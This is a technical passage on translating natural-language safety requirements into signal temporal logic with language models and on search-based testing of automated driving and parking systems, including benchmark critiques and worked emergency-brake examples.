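Engineers can still misread a requirement with fixed semantics if they don't know those semantics. In FRET's language, "when" starts an obligation at the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" starts one at every moment it is true. Suppose a rule requires the car to brake if anyone is in its path. A pedestrian steps out, the car brakes briefly and releases the brake, and a second pedestrian appears before the first has left. The condition has stayed true throughout, so the rule written with "when" requires no further braking, but the rule written with "whenever" does.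 FRET shows a diagram and an explanation of each sentence to help engineers notice such differences.

NASA researchers used FRET to formalise the requirements of ten control problems from Lockheed Martin, then checked them against Simulink models. A university team and an industrial partner used it on an aircraft engine controller, where they had to turn ambiguous sentences into formal ones. In both studies, people trained in formal methods wrote the requirements in FRET. The need for such expertise is the approach's main drawback, and the reason for interest in programs that accept ordinary English.

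### Translators trained on examples

Training a neural translator requires many pairs of sentences and formulas, and hardly any are public. For DeepSTL, He et al. therefore generated random formulas from a grammar and used templates to turn each one into English. This gave them 120,000 pairs, but with a vocabulary of only 265 words. Their network placed 98.7% of the symbols correctly on new sentences from the same generator, and 71.2% on 14 clear requirements from the literature, from which they had first removed unsupported units.

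*Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces KGST, a method that adds retrieval. A small language model, fine-tuned on sentence–formula pairs, drafts a formula. KGST then retrieves the five most similar pairs from the training data, and GPT-4 uses them to revise the draft. The examples seem to matter. On the team's dataset, GPT-4's score fell from 47.3% to 44.2% when it reviewed its own formulas without examples, while the revision step raised KGST's score from 49.6% to 55.9%.

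RESTL (2026) uses reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for several aspects of the formula and a curriculum that orders the training examples. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonSTL*, object that it still writes the formula in one step, without any visible reasoning. ReasonSTL, their own system, leaves durations, unit conversions, arithmetic and time differences to ordinary programs. If an aircraft must climb above 10,000 feet at 200 knots or more within half an hour, the tools return 3,048 metres, 102.89 metres per second and 1,800 seconds. The model then assembles

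F[0,1800](altitude > 3048 ∧ speed ≥ 102.89).

In training, an intermediate step earns at most half its reward if the final formula is wrong, and steps after the first mistake earn nothing. This discourages the model from learning tidy calculations that lead to wrong formulas.

The next table gives formula accuracy on the DeepSTL benchmark, as Ye and colleagues report it.

| System | Formula accuracy |
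|---|---|
| ReasonSTL-Direct | 81.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.0% |
| RESTL | 59.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.5% |
| KGST | 45.4% |
| DeepSTL | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, without special training | 11.3% |

ReasonSTL-Direct doesn't use tools, so its 81% doesn't show whether tools help. It is the small model in the last row after training, and comparing the two shows how much a model improves with training on this kind of sentence. The tools did help on STL-Bench, a benchmark by the same team in which 73% of the requirements involve a calculation. The full system reached 51% in English and 47% in Chinese there, against 42% and 33% for the direct version.

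### What the percentages count

Ye and colleagues use "formula accuracy" for the share of formulas that match the reference in full, ignoring the order of terms joined by "and" or "or" and allowing a small numerical tolerance. DeepSTL and KGST used the same name for the share of symbols in the right position. In an example from He and colleagues, "always ( y > 0 )" scores five out of six against "always ( x > 0 )". Writing "eventually" instead of "always" would also score five out of six, although the meaning is quite different. An extra symbol near the start shifts everything after it, so a nearly correct formula can get a very low score.

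The DeepSTL and KGST figures in the table match those in the KGST paper to four digits, so the table probably mixes the two measures, which makes the gap between the top and bottom rows hard to interpret. DeepSTL's 20% is also far below the 98.7% that its developers measured. The KGST team trained on 14,000 pairs, while He and colleagues trained on 97,200, which may explain part of the drop.

Neither measure tests whether two formulas mean the same thing. In one of KGST's published examples, the reference contains |z₂| > 0.5 and the output contains "z₂ < −0.5 or z₂ > 0.5", which is equivalent but shares few symbols with the reference. Formulas with different meanings can also count as matches. Ye and colleagues set their tolerance at 0.1, and if this applies to seconds, braking limits of 0.5 and 0.6 seconds count as the same.

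It is difficult to decide whether two arbitrary STL formulas always agree. ClarifySTL approximates this by evaluating both formulas on sampled traces and measuring the share of traces on which they give the same verdict. It calls this share "semantic robustness", which is unrelated to the robustness value of a trace. The measure can overstate how similar two formulas are, since quite different formulas can agree on many traces.

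People can judge meaning directly, and their judgments produced a different ranking on STL-Bench than exact match did. In the table below, the exact-match columns cover the test set, and the human columns cover 100 random cases per language.

| System | Exact match, English | Human judges, English | Exact match, Chinese | Human judges, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% | 47% | 51% |
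| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% | 27% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% | 27% | 49% |

ReasonSTL scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.7 on exact matching, but the judges found no real difference between them. Most of its lead came from learning the benchmark's conventions, such as writing `rpm` rather than `rotational_speed`. Its practical advantage is that, with four billion parameters, it can run on a company's own computers, so confidential requirements stay within the company.

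Some of the reference formulas are also wrong. One requirement keeps a robot arm within a 5-centimetre radius of a target, but the reference formula allows only 5 millimetres to each side, so a correct translation would be marked wrong. Other cases are debatable, such as a requirement in which a current "surges past" 75 amperes. GPT-5.4 translated this as the moment of crossing the threshold, whereas the reference formula describes the state of being above it. Many engineers would read the phrase as GPT-5.4 did, but Ye and colleagues found errors of this type in 30 of the 75 wrong answers they analysed.

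One of ReasonSTL's failures was an error of scope. The written requirement was for an antenna's pitch to stay below 1.2 degrees for 120 seconds and, whenever it exceeded 0.8 degrees, to return below 0.5 within 15 seconds. ReasonSTL got every number right but closed the bracket of "always" too early, so the rule about returning below 0.5 applied only at time zero.

### Asking questions before translating

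ClarifySTL tries to repair the sentence first. A fine-tuned model flags vague parts, GPT-4o generates questions about them for the user and rewrites the requirement with the answers, and the process repeats until the model finds nothing more. To detect ambiguity, a second stage generates several formulas from the same sentence, translates them back into English and compares the results. Where they differ, the sentence probably has more than one reading, and the program prompts the user to choose the intended one. With GPT-4o, reviewers rated 94.6% of the resulting questions as correct when the program compared the English versions, against 67.1% when it compared the formulas.

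On the DeepSTL benchmark, this method scored 67.1% by symbol position, against 52.8% for KGST in the same comparison, and took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement. The ten people who answered the questions had at least three years of experience with STL, so a parking engineer might give less useful answers. The model that detects vagueness was right in 91% of cases, against 79% for computer science students and 68% for the best general language model tested. But GPT-4o had created the vague sentences in that test by making clear ones less precise, and the winning model had been trained on sentences of the same kind.

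The ClarifySTL paper's main example shows what the method leaves unchecked. A user writes that during seconds 10 to 150, if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2, signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The program asks what value x₂ should decrease, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user answers that they start the first time x₁ exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

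F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5).

Both sides of the arrow measure time from the start of the recording. The left side is true if x₁ exceeds 0.2 at any moment between seconds 10 and 150. If it is true, the right side requires x₂ to be below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds, regardless of when x₁ exceeds 0.2. Two invented traces show the effect.

| | Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ first exceeds 0.2 | At 100 s | At 100 s |
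| x₂ from 0 to 30 s | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| x₂ from 100 to 130 s | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Verdict if the 30 s start at the crossing | Violated | Satisfied |
| Verdict of the published formula | Satisfied | Violated |

Moving the arrow inside an "always" gives G[10,150](x₁ > 0.2 → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)). This requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 for 30 seconds from every moment when x₁ is above 0.2, which is stricter than what the user asked for. To cover only the first crossing, a small program can compute a signal that is true only at that moment, and the formula can use this signal as its condition.

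The formula also turns "decrease 0.5" into "stay below 0.5". If x₂ falls from 2.0 to 1.5, it has decreased by 0.5 but violates the formula. If it stays at 0.3, it satisfies the formula without decreasing. The program's question caused this error, because the answer "0.5" could mean an amount or a level. The user answered both questions reasonably but still got a wrong formula because nobody checked the last step.

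### Translating the formula back

Ye and Yin check that last step by having a second program translate each formula back into English. This program has no access to the original requirement, so it cannot use it to correct a mistake in the formula. The user then accepts the English version or explains what is wrong with it, for up to ten rounds, and never has to read a formula. In the ClarifySTL example, the user would have read that x₂ stays below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds, and could have objected.

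One of their published cases concerns parking. Any time the vehicle reaches the approach zone, the parking planner must become active within 2 seconds. A small model needed three attempts:

1. G[0,2](at_zone → planner_active). The English version applied the rule "throughout the first 2 seconds", and the simulated user objected.
2. F[0,2](at_zone → planner_active). Now the rule had to hold only at some point in those 2 seconds.
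3. G(at_zone → F[0,2] planner_active). The deadline now runs from the vehicle's presence in the zone, and the simulated user accepted.

Even the third version differs slightly from the sentence, because it applies at every moment in the zone, not only on arrival. If the planner switched off for three seconds while the car was waiting there, that would violate the formula.

The full test used 500 requirements that experts had written for driver assistance, drones, automated transport vehicles and smart homes.

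| Model | One attempt | With feedback | Corrections per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 88.6% | 99.2% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.0% | 99.2% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 81.4% | 99.0% | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.4% | 98.0% | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.2% | 76.0% | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 17.6% | 48.0% | 5.34 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8.34 |

The content of the corrections matters more than the extra attempts. In a separate test, Qwen3.8-Max reached 99.5% with specific corrections and 89.9% when told only that its formula was wrong. The smallest model could hardly use corrections.

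The "with feedback" column counts acceptances by a panel of three language models, so experts audited 634 accepted formulas and confirmed 629 (99.2%). For driver assistance, they confirmed 145 of 146. The four strongest models got a formula accepted for every driver-assistance requirement. If the audit is representative, then with feedback the best models produce a correct formula for about 98% of the requirements.

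Ye and Yin interpret the 89% as a ceiling for translation in one attempt. Much of the shortfall comes from their test set, which deliberately includes 43 requirements that lack necessary information. A translator that failed only on these would score 91.4%. Ye and Yin add that the proportion of such requirements in the test set does not show how common they are in practice.

Some of the published examples also suggest caution about the automatic judge. One requirement was that a car's hazard lights start flashing within half a second whenever the driver presses the switch or the car places an emergency call. The accepted formula, as printed, has no "always", so it applies only at time zero. Another required a drone to reach an altitude band within 40 seconds and stay there for 5 minutes. The first attempt, F[0,40](in_band ∧ G[0,300] in_band), was correct, but the judge rejected it. Seven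 rounds later it accepted a formula in which the drone is outside the band until it is inside. Under the paper's definition of "until", the drone would have to be inside and outside at the same moment, so no flight could satisfy the formula. Ye and Yin picked these cases to illustrate long exchanges, so the cases do not contradict the audit. But a team could have exposed both errors with little effort by evaluating each formula on one run that meets the requirement and one that violates it.

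The translation back into English can fail too. In a smart-home example, the formula was correct from the start, but the program kept translating "greater than" as "not equal to", and the exchange ended after ten rounds without agreement. That mistake only wasted time, but a mistranslation that hid an error in the formula would be worse. STL has few operators, so a team could produce the English with fixed rules instead of a language model.

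Ye and Yin also replaced the simulated user with real people, who supplied 40 requirements and worked through each one with all seven models. Of the 280 sessions, 202 ended with an accepted formula. For the four strongest models, the figure was 154 of 160, after an average of 0.6 corrections. Ye and Yin counted acceptances, so their results do not show how many of these formulas were correct.

### Why 89% and 50% can both be right

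Strong models translated about 89% of Ye and Yin's requirements correctly in one attempt, while human judges accepted only about half of the best systems' formulas on STL-Bench. Experts wrote Ye and Yin's requirements, other experts cross-checked them, and the translator received definitions of the available signals. For STL-Bench, a language model instead wrote sentences to match formulas already set by a template, and people checked only a sample. If a sentence doesn't quite match its formula, no translator can do well on it.

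The STL-Bench requirements are also harder. Almost three-quarters need a calculation, and 30% are in the three highest complexity levels, with four to eight comparisons per formula. The models were different too. With 100 cases per language, the judges' 50% could easily be 40% or 60%.

A parking team's requirements probably fall between the two. The team knows its signals and can list them for the translator, as Ye and Yin did. But if its sentences resemble the published ones He and colleagues collected, about a third will lack key information, compared with 8.6% in Ye and Yin's test. The team would do better to measure the error rate on fifty of its own requirements than to rely on either figure.

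### What a reader's approval is worth

Back-translation depends on the judgement of the person who reads the English version. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people judge specifications by showing 62 participants a simple game of capture the flag and STL constraints on the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some could lose, or whether no plan could meet them. They were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

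The participants did lean towards approval, usually accepting both valid specifications and those that allowed a loss. Writing the constraints in English instead of symbols did not help significantly, although many participants preferred it. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

This task is harder than checking a translation because these participants had to work out everything a rule permits, whereas Ye and Yin's users compare two descriptions of the same rule. Siu and colleagues cite a study of linear temporal logic in which people made many mistakes when they turned English into formulas but did well when they turned formulas into English, which supports the use of back-translation. A reader's approval is therefore reasonable evidence that the formula matches the sentence, but weak evidence that the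 rule will keep anybody safe.

The tendency to approve also weakens the check, so a high acceptance rate can be a sign of careless judging. Ye and Yin simulated a careless judge by adding wrong acceptances at a rate of 10%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the share of accepted formulas rose to 92%, while the share of correct ones fell from 76% to 62.5%. With Qwen3.8-Max, the correct share fell only from 99.5% to 97.4%, because a strong translator produces fewer wrong formulas for the judge to approve.

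Siu and colleagues suggest asking people to choose among several specifications instead of approving one, and showing them example runs. A program can easily combine the two by searching for a trace on which two candidate formulas disagree, such as trace A in the ClarifySTL example, and asking the engineer whether that drive should pass.

### The emergency brake requirement, decision by decision

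Under the emergency brake requirement, UC-AVP-05, the vehicle must brake fully when the detector reports a pedestrian who is too close in both distance and time. The translator has to make at least eight decisions to turn this one-sentence requirement into a formula.

| Wording | Open question | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| "The detector reports" | The detector's list or the true positions? | The detector's list |
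| "A pedestrian" | Must the same person meet both conditions? | Yes |
| "If" | Only when the danger begins, or as long as it lasts? | As long as it lasts |
| D_safety and T_safety | Which values? | 2.5 m and 0.88 s |
| "Brake fully" | How soon? | Within 0.5 s |
| "At least −7 m/ss" | Harder or softer than 7? | 7 or harder |
| The same phrase | What does the minus sign mean in reverse? | Braking always reduces the speed |
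| No end stated | When may the car release the brakes? | When it has practically stopped |

Let `danger` be true when at least one reported pedestrian in the car's path meets both conditions, and let b be the rate at which the car's speed falls, in metres per second squared. The result is

G(danger → F[0,0.5]((b ≥ 7) U (|v| ≤ 0.05))).

The first choice suits a test of the brake alone. For a test of the whole car, the team can keep the formula and compute `danger` from the simulator's true positions instead.

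Whether both conditions must hold for the same person affects the program that computes `danger`. Suppose the car drives at 2.5 metres per second. One pedestrian is 2 metres ahead and walking away at 1 metre per second, which leaves 1.3 seconds to a collision. Another is 3.6 metres ahead and jogging towards the car at 2 metres per second, which leaves 0.8 seconds. Neither pedestrian meets both conditions. A program that takes the smallest distance and the smallest time separately would combine the first pedestrian's 2 metres with the second's 0.8 seconds and report danger.

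The minus sign matters because the car may reverse at up to 1 metre per second. Its speed v is then negative, and an acceleration of −7 would make it go backwards faster. The simpler rule (a ≤ −7) U (v ≤ 0.05) also fails in reverse, because v is already below 0.05, so the rule is satisfied at once and the car need not brake.

In English, the formula means that whenever the detector reports a pedestrian in the car's path who is at most 2.5 metres away and less than 0.88 seconds from a collision, the car starts to brake fully within half a second and continues until it has practically stopped. This translation matches the original sentence, and most engineers would probably approve the formula.

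A trace with only the jogger shows what they would have approved. At 3.6 metres he is already less than 0.88 seconds from a collision, but the rule does not apply until he is 2.5 metres away. If the car then uses the full half second, it hits him at about 2.1 metres per second. If the half second had started at 3.6 metres, the car would have stopped about 20 centimetres short of him. The fault is in the written requirement, either in the word "and" or in the value of D_safety, so even a perfect translation would have kept it. Changing "and" to "or" would protect the jogger, but the car would also brake for anyone walking ahead of it within 2.5 metres. Making D_safety grow with the closing speed avoids both problems.

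## Searching for critical test cases

A hand calculation was enough to find the jogger scenario that exposes the fault in the emergency brake requirement. With six parameters and a learned object detector, a hand calculation would not be enough, so testers use a program to search the scenarios.

### Critical, rare, difficult and unavoidable

A critical scenario is a concrete scenario in which the system breaks a requirement or comes close to breaking it. "Close" must be defined by a threshold, such as passing a pedestrian with less than 20 centimetres to spare. Criticality depends on the system, so the hidden-pedestrian scenario can be critical for one software version but not for the next.

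Rare or difficult scenarios are not necessarily critical. A man carrying a ladder through the garage at night is unusual, but the car may stop well short of him. Reversing into a narrow bay is difficult, but a car can do it many times without touching anything. Some crashes are of little use for testing the brake because it could not have prevented them, as when a pedestrian steps out 1 metre ahead of a car at full speed.

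Other definitions of criticality don't include the requirement. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines criticality as the combined risk to everyone involved if the traffic situation continues, and notes that most metrics capture only some aspects of this risk. For example, time to collision stays infinite for a pedestrian walking beside the lane until the pedestrian turns into the lane.

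*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* explains how harm occurs. A triggering condition, such as glare, makes the detector miss a pedestrian. If it misses him in only one image, the tracking software will probably fill the gap. If the error persists, it causes harm only if somebody is close to the car. Testers can therefore search for conditions that cause errors, for situations in which an error would hurt someone, or for combinations of the two. In the car park, a reflection on a wet floor could trigger an error, and the hidden pedestrian is a situation that leaves little time to recover from one.

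### The falsification loop

Falsification means trying to make a formula false. The program does not need to know how the car works inside, only how to run it:

1. A sampler picks a value for each parameter, such as the car's speed and the delay until the second pedestrian steps out.
2. The simulator runs this concrete scenario and records the trace.
3. A specification monitor computes the formula's robustness on the trace.
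4. The sampler stores the result and picks the next values.

The loop ends when the time or run limit is reached. Robustness matters in step 4 because it can show which direction to search even when every run passes. If two runs pass but the smallest gap to the pedestrian shrinks from 0.9 to 0.4 metres as the delay grows, a longer delay is worth trying.

Passive samplers choose test cases without using the results of earlier runs. The simplest draws values at random. A Halton sequence instead follows a fixed rule that spreads the points evenly. For two parameters, it usually takes the fractions 1/2, 1/4, 3/4 and so on for one, and 1/3, 2/3, 1/9 and so on for the other. Each new point tends to fall into a gap between earlier ones. The runs do not depend on one another, so a team can divide them among many computers.

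Guided samplers use earlier results to choose the next test. Molin and colleagues recommend them when each simulation takes a lot of computation or when the critical cases fill a small part of the search space. They also combine well with systematic sampling. In *Paracosm* (2019), a test tool for automated driving, systematic sampling removed large unexplored gaps, and adding optimisation helped find the relevant cases with a jaywalking pedestrian.

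### How GLIS chooses the next run

One guided method fits a surrogate, a cheap mathematical approximation of the results so far, and consults it before each expensive run. Bemporad (2019), in *Global optimization via inverse distance weighting and radial basis functions*, introduced a method of this kind called GLIS. It starts with a few scattered runs and fits the surrogate f̂ to their robustness values. The next run is the point x with the lowest value of

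a(x) = f̂(x) − α s(x) − δ ΔF z(x).

The first term is the predicted robustness, which favours points where the surrogate predicts a failure. The term s(x) is large where nearby results differ, making the prediction uncertain. The term z(x) is zero at tested points and grows with distance from them, regardless of the results. ΔF is the difference between the highest and lowest results so far, which keeps the terms comparable in size. The settings α and δ determine how strongly the search favours uncertain and unvisited regions.

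Suppose only the delay varies, from 0 to 2 seconds, and three runs have been done. In this example, the smallest gap to the pedestrian was 1.2 metres at a delay of 0 seconds, 0.3 metres at 1.6 seconds and 0.5 metres at 2 seconds. The table compares two candidates for the next run, with α = 1 and δ = 0.5. The calculation uses the simpler of Bemporad's two surrogates, a weighted average in which nearby results count more, with the delay rescaled from −1 to 1.

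| Delay | Predicted gap f̂ | Uncertainty s | Distance term z | a(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 s, next to the best result | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 s, in the middle of the large gap | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

Based on the prediction alone, 1.7 seconds would be the better choice, but GLIS selects 0.8 seconds because so little is known about that region. If α and δ were zero, the search would rely only on existing results. Because this surrogate never predicts a value below the lowest result so far, the search would return to 1.6 seconds and gain no new information. If δ were very large, the search would spread its runs over the whole range and take longer to converge on a failure.

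On ten standard test functions, GLIS performed about as well as Bayesian optimisation, a better-known surrogate method, and needed about a seventh of the computing time on average. That saving matters less for a driving test, where running the simulator takes most of the computing time.

### The emergency-braking experiment

Molin and colleagues tested the whole loop on their highway scenario, in which the car in front brakes abruptly. The ego vehicle has a very simple emergency brake that applies fully whenever an object in its lane is closer than a set distance. They described the scenario in Scenic and ran it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. VerifAI, a test framework from Berkeley, passed the values to the simulator, and the monitor library RTAMT computed the robustness of the RSS following-distance rule.

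The search varied two parameters: the distance at which the brake applies (25 to 45 metres) and the ego vehicle's target speed (9 to 11 metres per second). The front car's speed was fixed at 10 metres per second and the starting distance at 30 metres. In 70 runs each, the Halton sequence found 2 critical scenarios and GLIS found 11. Most of the GLIS runs were at high speeds and short braking distances, as Molin and colleagues had expected.

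The experiment shows that the tools work together and that feedback can concentrate the runs where failures occur. It is weaker evidence of how much better GLIS is, because it compares only one search per method. A "critical scenario" here is a breach of the RSS rule, which need not end in a collision.

The choice of parameters also limits the result. The braking distance is a setting of the car rather than a property of the traffic, and a finished car would have one fixed value. Lowering it until the car fails helps an engineer choose the setting, but it does not test the finished car. The published scenario starts the cars 30 metres apart. If the experiment did the same, any braking distance above 30 metres made the ego vehicle brake at once, before the front car had done anything. These values cover three-quarters of the range, so most runs in an evenly spread sample would have used them.

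### Parameters that nobody set

The simulator needed more than 25 values, such as the weather, that Molin and colleagues' description left out. They call these values "implicit parameters". GLIS did not receive them, so the same speed and braking distance could produce different robustness values, mostly because factors such as the shape of the road differed.

Such noise can cause a search to rank sets of values in the wrong order. Suppose one set leaves an average gap of 0.5 metres and another leaves 0.2 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 metres from run to run. If the program runs each set once, it has about a 30% chance of ranking the safer one as more dangerous. Averaging five runs of each lowers the chance to about 12% but requires five times as many runs.

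A team can instead fix the implicit parameters, which makes runs repeatable but may exclude the curve on which the car fails, or add them to the search, which then needs many more runs. Molin and colleagues describe this as a balance and offer no general rule. A reasonable compromise is to let the implicit parameters vary, store their values with each trace, and check afterwards whether the failures have a value in common. If ten of eleven failures happened on the same bend, for example, the road should be added to the search parameters.

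A test can give different results when rerun, even if every value is stored. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of the driving scenarios run in CARLA were potentially flaky, meaning the same test could pass once and fail the next time. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and programs running in parallel among the causes. A team should therefore repeat a failing run several times and report how often it failed.

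### OpenSBT and searches with several objectives

The parking platform uses a different search tool, OpenSBT. Sorokin, Munaro and Safin (2023) describe it in *OpenSBT* as a framework in which a team can replace the simulator, the search method or the scoring without rewriting the rest. They connected it to CARLA and to Prescan, the commercial simulator in the parking platform. In Prescan, they tested the valet parking system's emergency brake with a hidden pedestrian who starts to cross in front of the car.

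The search varies the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance between them when the pedestrian starts walking. It scores each run on the smallest distance between car and pedestrian, which it minimises, and the car's speed when they are closest, which it maximises. Speed is included because the parking system's safety goal allows contact with a stationary car. The table shows four illustrative runs.

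| Run | Smallest distance | Speed at that moment | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 1.2 m/s | The car hits the pedestrian |
| B | 0 m | 0 m/s | The pedestrian walks into the stopped car |
| C | 0.3 m | 2.5 m/s | The car passes close by |
| D | 0.5 m | 2.0 m/s | The car passes at a greater distance |

One run dominates another if it is at least as critical on both objectives and more critical on one. A dominates B, and C dominates D. Neither A nor C dominates the other, so the search keeps both. The runs that no other run dominates form the Pareto set. Unlike a single combined score, this method does not require deciding how many centimetres of distance are worth a given increase in speed.

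The Pareto set can contain runs, such as C, that have no failure. OpenSBT therefore also has a criticality function. In this example, it marks a run as critical only if the distance is zero and the speed is above zero.

The tests in CARLA used NSGA-II, an evolutionary search algorithm. It starts with a population of scenarios, for example 50, and favours those that few others dominate. It then mixes their parameters and changes some values at random. If the pedestrian starts late in one scenario and moves fast in another, a new scenario may combine both traits. For the parking brake, OpenSBT ran a variant of NSGA-II that adds decision trees to find promising regions.

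After a search, OpenSBT also uses a decision tree to summarise where the failures lie. In the published CARLA example, which tests another emergency brake, one condition for critical behaviour is a car speed below 8.33 metres per second (30 km/h). Faster cars need longer to stop, but a fast car may have passed before the pedestrian reaches its path. Engineers should replay the runs before they turn such a condition into a limit on the ODD, because it could wrongly suggest that making the car drive faster would fix the problem.

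The search limits matter just as much. That example allows car speeds up to 22 metres per second, but a search for the parking system should cap them at 2.8 metres per second to avoid spending time on crashes outside the ODD. Denso's engineers used OpenSBT to compare several search algorithms on an emergency braking system and gave positive feedback. This supports OpenSBT's usefulness but does not show which algorithm finds the most faults.

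### Scenarios from a language model's specification

A search over three or six parameters can only vary an existing scenario. Zeng and colleagues generate new scenarios from plain-language descriptions, such as "the car in front brakes hard". A language model drafts an STL specification in which each clause names the road user whose motion may be changed and those that may only be observed. The table shows simplified versions of three clauses from their specification for this kind of scenario, where they call the braking front car the attacker.

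| Clause | Road user it may move | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Front car | It brakes harder than 3.5 m/s² for 1 second, and an ego vehicle that did not react would hit it |
| Observation | Front car | Its braking exceeds 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds, which marks the start of the visible danger |
| Response | Ego vehicle | From 0.6 seconds after that start, it stays at least 0.5 m behind the front car |

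A program called a type checker then tests the draft specification against fixed rules. For instance, it rejects a response clause that applies from the start of the scene, because the ego vehicle would be reacting to a danger it could not yet observe. The language model receives the error message and has up to three rounds to correct the draft.

The search starts with an ordinary traffic scene, either from a diffusion model (a neural network that generates realistic traffic from random noise) or from recorded traffic with a planner's path for the ego vehicle. An optimiser looks for a small change that makes the scene satisfy the specification. It moves the attacker first, while the ego vehicle keeps its original path. Then it holds the attacker's path fixed and computes the ego vehicle's response. Finally, a monitor for the same specification accepts or rejects the scene.

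Assigning each clause to one road user is essential. When Zeng and colleagues removed this restriction, the optimiser satisfied "stay clear of the front car" by moving the front car away, and the share of valid scenarios fell from 71% to 1%. A scenario counted as valid only if independent checks confirmed, among other things, that the danger was real and that the ego vehicle could avoid a collision.

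The main comparison used 400 cases of cars that cut in or brake. The strongest competing method, a weighted sum of hand-written goals, produced valid scenarios in 57% of cases. Zeng and colleagues' method improved on that rate by 0.14 (95% interval 0.09 to 0.18). They had tuned the competing method's weights for each scenario type but used the same settings for their own method throughout. They credit the gain to the separation of roles. There is less support for their choice to have the language model output STL. In the comparison they had planned in advance, STL specifications beat program code by only 0.04, with an interval that includes zero.

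A wider test used the list of 37 pre-crash situations that the US road safety agency NHTSA uses to classify accidents. The public data could express 16 of these, and the method produced at least one valid scenario for 11. These 11 types account for 46.9% of crashes, but the method does not necessarily cover that share of what happens in crashes, since four of the types have only one valid scenario each. Across all 16 types, 38 of 304 attempts succeeded, or one in eight. For the crossing pedestrian, the type closest to the parking case, 4 of 16 attempts succeeded, all from a single starting scene.

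Valid scenarios can also be easy. In the braking scenes, an ego vehicle that reacted on time typically needed to brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared. Even so, two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the generated scenes than on the unedited ones. Zeng and colleagues then required the danger to be more urgent, so that an ego vehicle that had not yet reacted would already need to brake at more than 4 metres per second squared when it was allowed to start responding. On the 64 city braking cases that were valid under this condition, one planner's failure rate rose from 13% to 42%.

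They also used generated scenes to retrain a planner. The table gives its failure rate on critical test scenarios and its progress on the unedited versions of those scenes. Progress is the distance travelled relative to the recorded driver, and the table shows its change from the planner without added scenes. Headway is the time gap between the ego vehicle and the car in front.

| Scenes added to the training data | Failures | Change in progress |
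|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| Unedited scenes | 40.5% | +0.013 |
| Generated scenes | 34.0% | −0.011 |
| Generated scenes with a 1.5-second headway | 26.7% | −0.037 |
| The same, with more urgent braking | 24.2% | −0.042 |
| Scenes from the weighted method with a 1.5-second headway | 21.7% | −0.045 |

Most of the improvement came from the longer headway in the example responses, which also improved the competing generator's results. The planner learned to keep more distance, which slowed its progress. The first row also looks somewhat worse than it should, because Zeng and colleagues selected test scenarios on which the original planner or the one without added scenes had failed or come close to the attacker. Their comparisons between planners trained on generated scenes do not have this bias.

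The method works on the paths of road users and does not simulate cameras. It could generate a pedestrian who walks out at a bad moment but could not show whether the parking system's detector recognises him.

### When simulators disagree

A failure in simulation may be caused by the simulator rather than the driving system. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran one lane-keeping system on the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car left its lane in two of them but not in the third. Their tool, MultiSim, runs each test in several simulators during the search and favours tests that fail in all of them. On average, 70% of the failures it found were reproduced across simulators, compared with 47% of those found by searching in a single simulator.

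Agreement between simulators is useful evidence, but it can mislead because they may share the same simplification. When they disagree, the reason may be that only the more realistic simulator can show the fault. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two errors that a fast, simple simulator can make. It may report a failure that a detailed simulator does not confirm, which wastes time, or miss one that the detailed simulator shows, which is worse.

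SimFusion extends OpenSBT with a predictor of whether a simple and a detailed simulator will agree on a scenario. SimFusion runs the scenario in the simple simulator if agreement is likely and in the detailed one otherwise. In one of the three test scenarios, a pedestrian crossed in front of a car with an emergency brake. The simple simulator gave the car the true positions of all obstacles, while the detailed one simulated laser-based detection. Over the three scenarios, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as a search in the detailed simulator alone, with 31% fewer runs of the detailed simulator. The team first has to run a sample of scenarios in both simulators to train the predictor.

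The parking platform can also feed the planner either the true positions or the detector's list. A search with true positions can test the brake and the planner, but it will miss every crash that starts with an undetected pedestrian. The failures described as "confirmed" in these studies were confirmed by another simulator. *Reflections on Surrogate-Assisted Search-Based Testing* (2023) describes a study that compared simulated results with those from a physical platform and found major gaps, so a team should repeat at least some failures on a test track.

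### From a failure to a fault

If the search returns a run in which the parking car hits the hidden pedestrian, engineers should rule out several explanations other than a fault in the car before they change it.

| Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Random variation in the simulator | Repeat the run with the same values |
| Unrealistic physics or images | Use a second simulator or a test track |
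| Conditions outside the ODD | Evaluate the ODD's formula on the trace |
| Another road user broke an assumption | Evaluate the contract's assumption separately |
| A crash that no car could have avoided | Look for a response that avoids it |
| A formula that does not express the requirement | Have an engineer watch the run |

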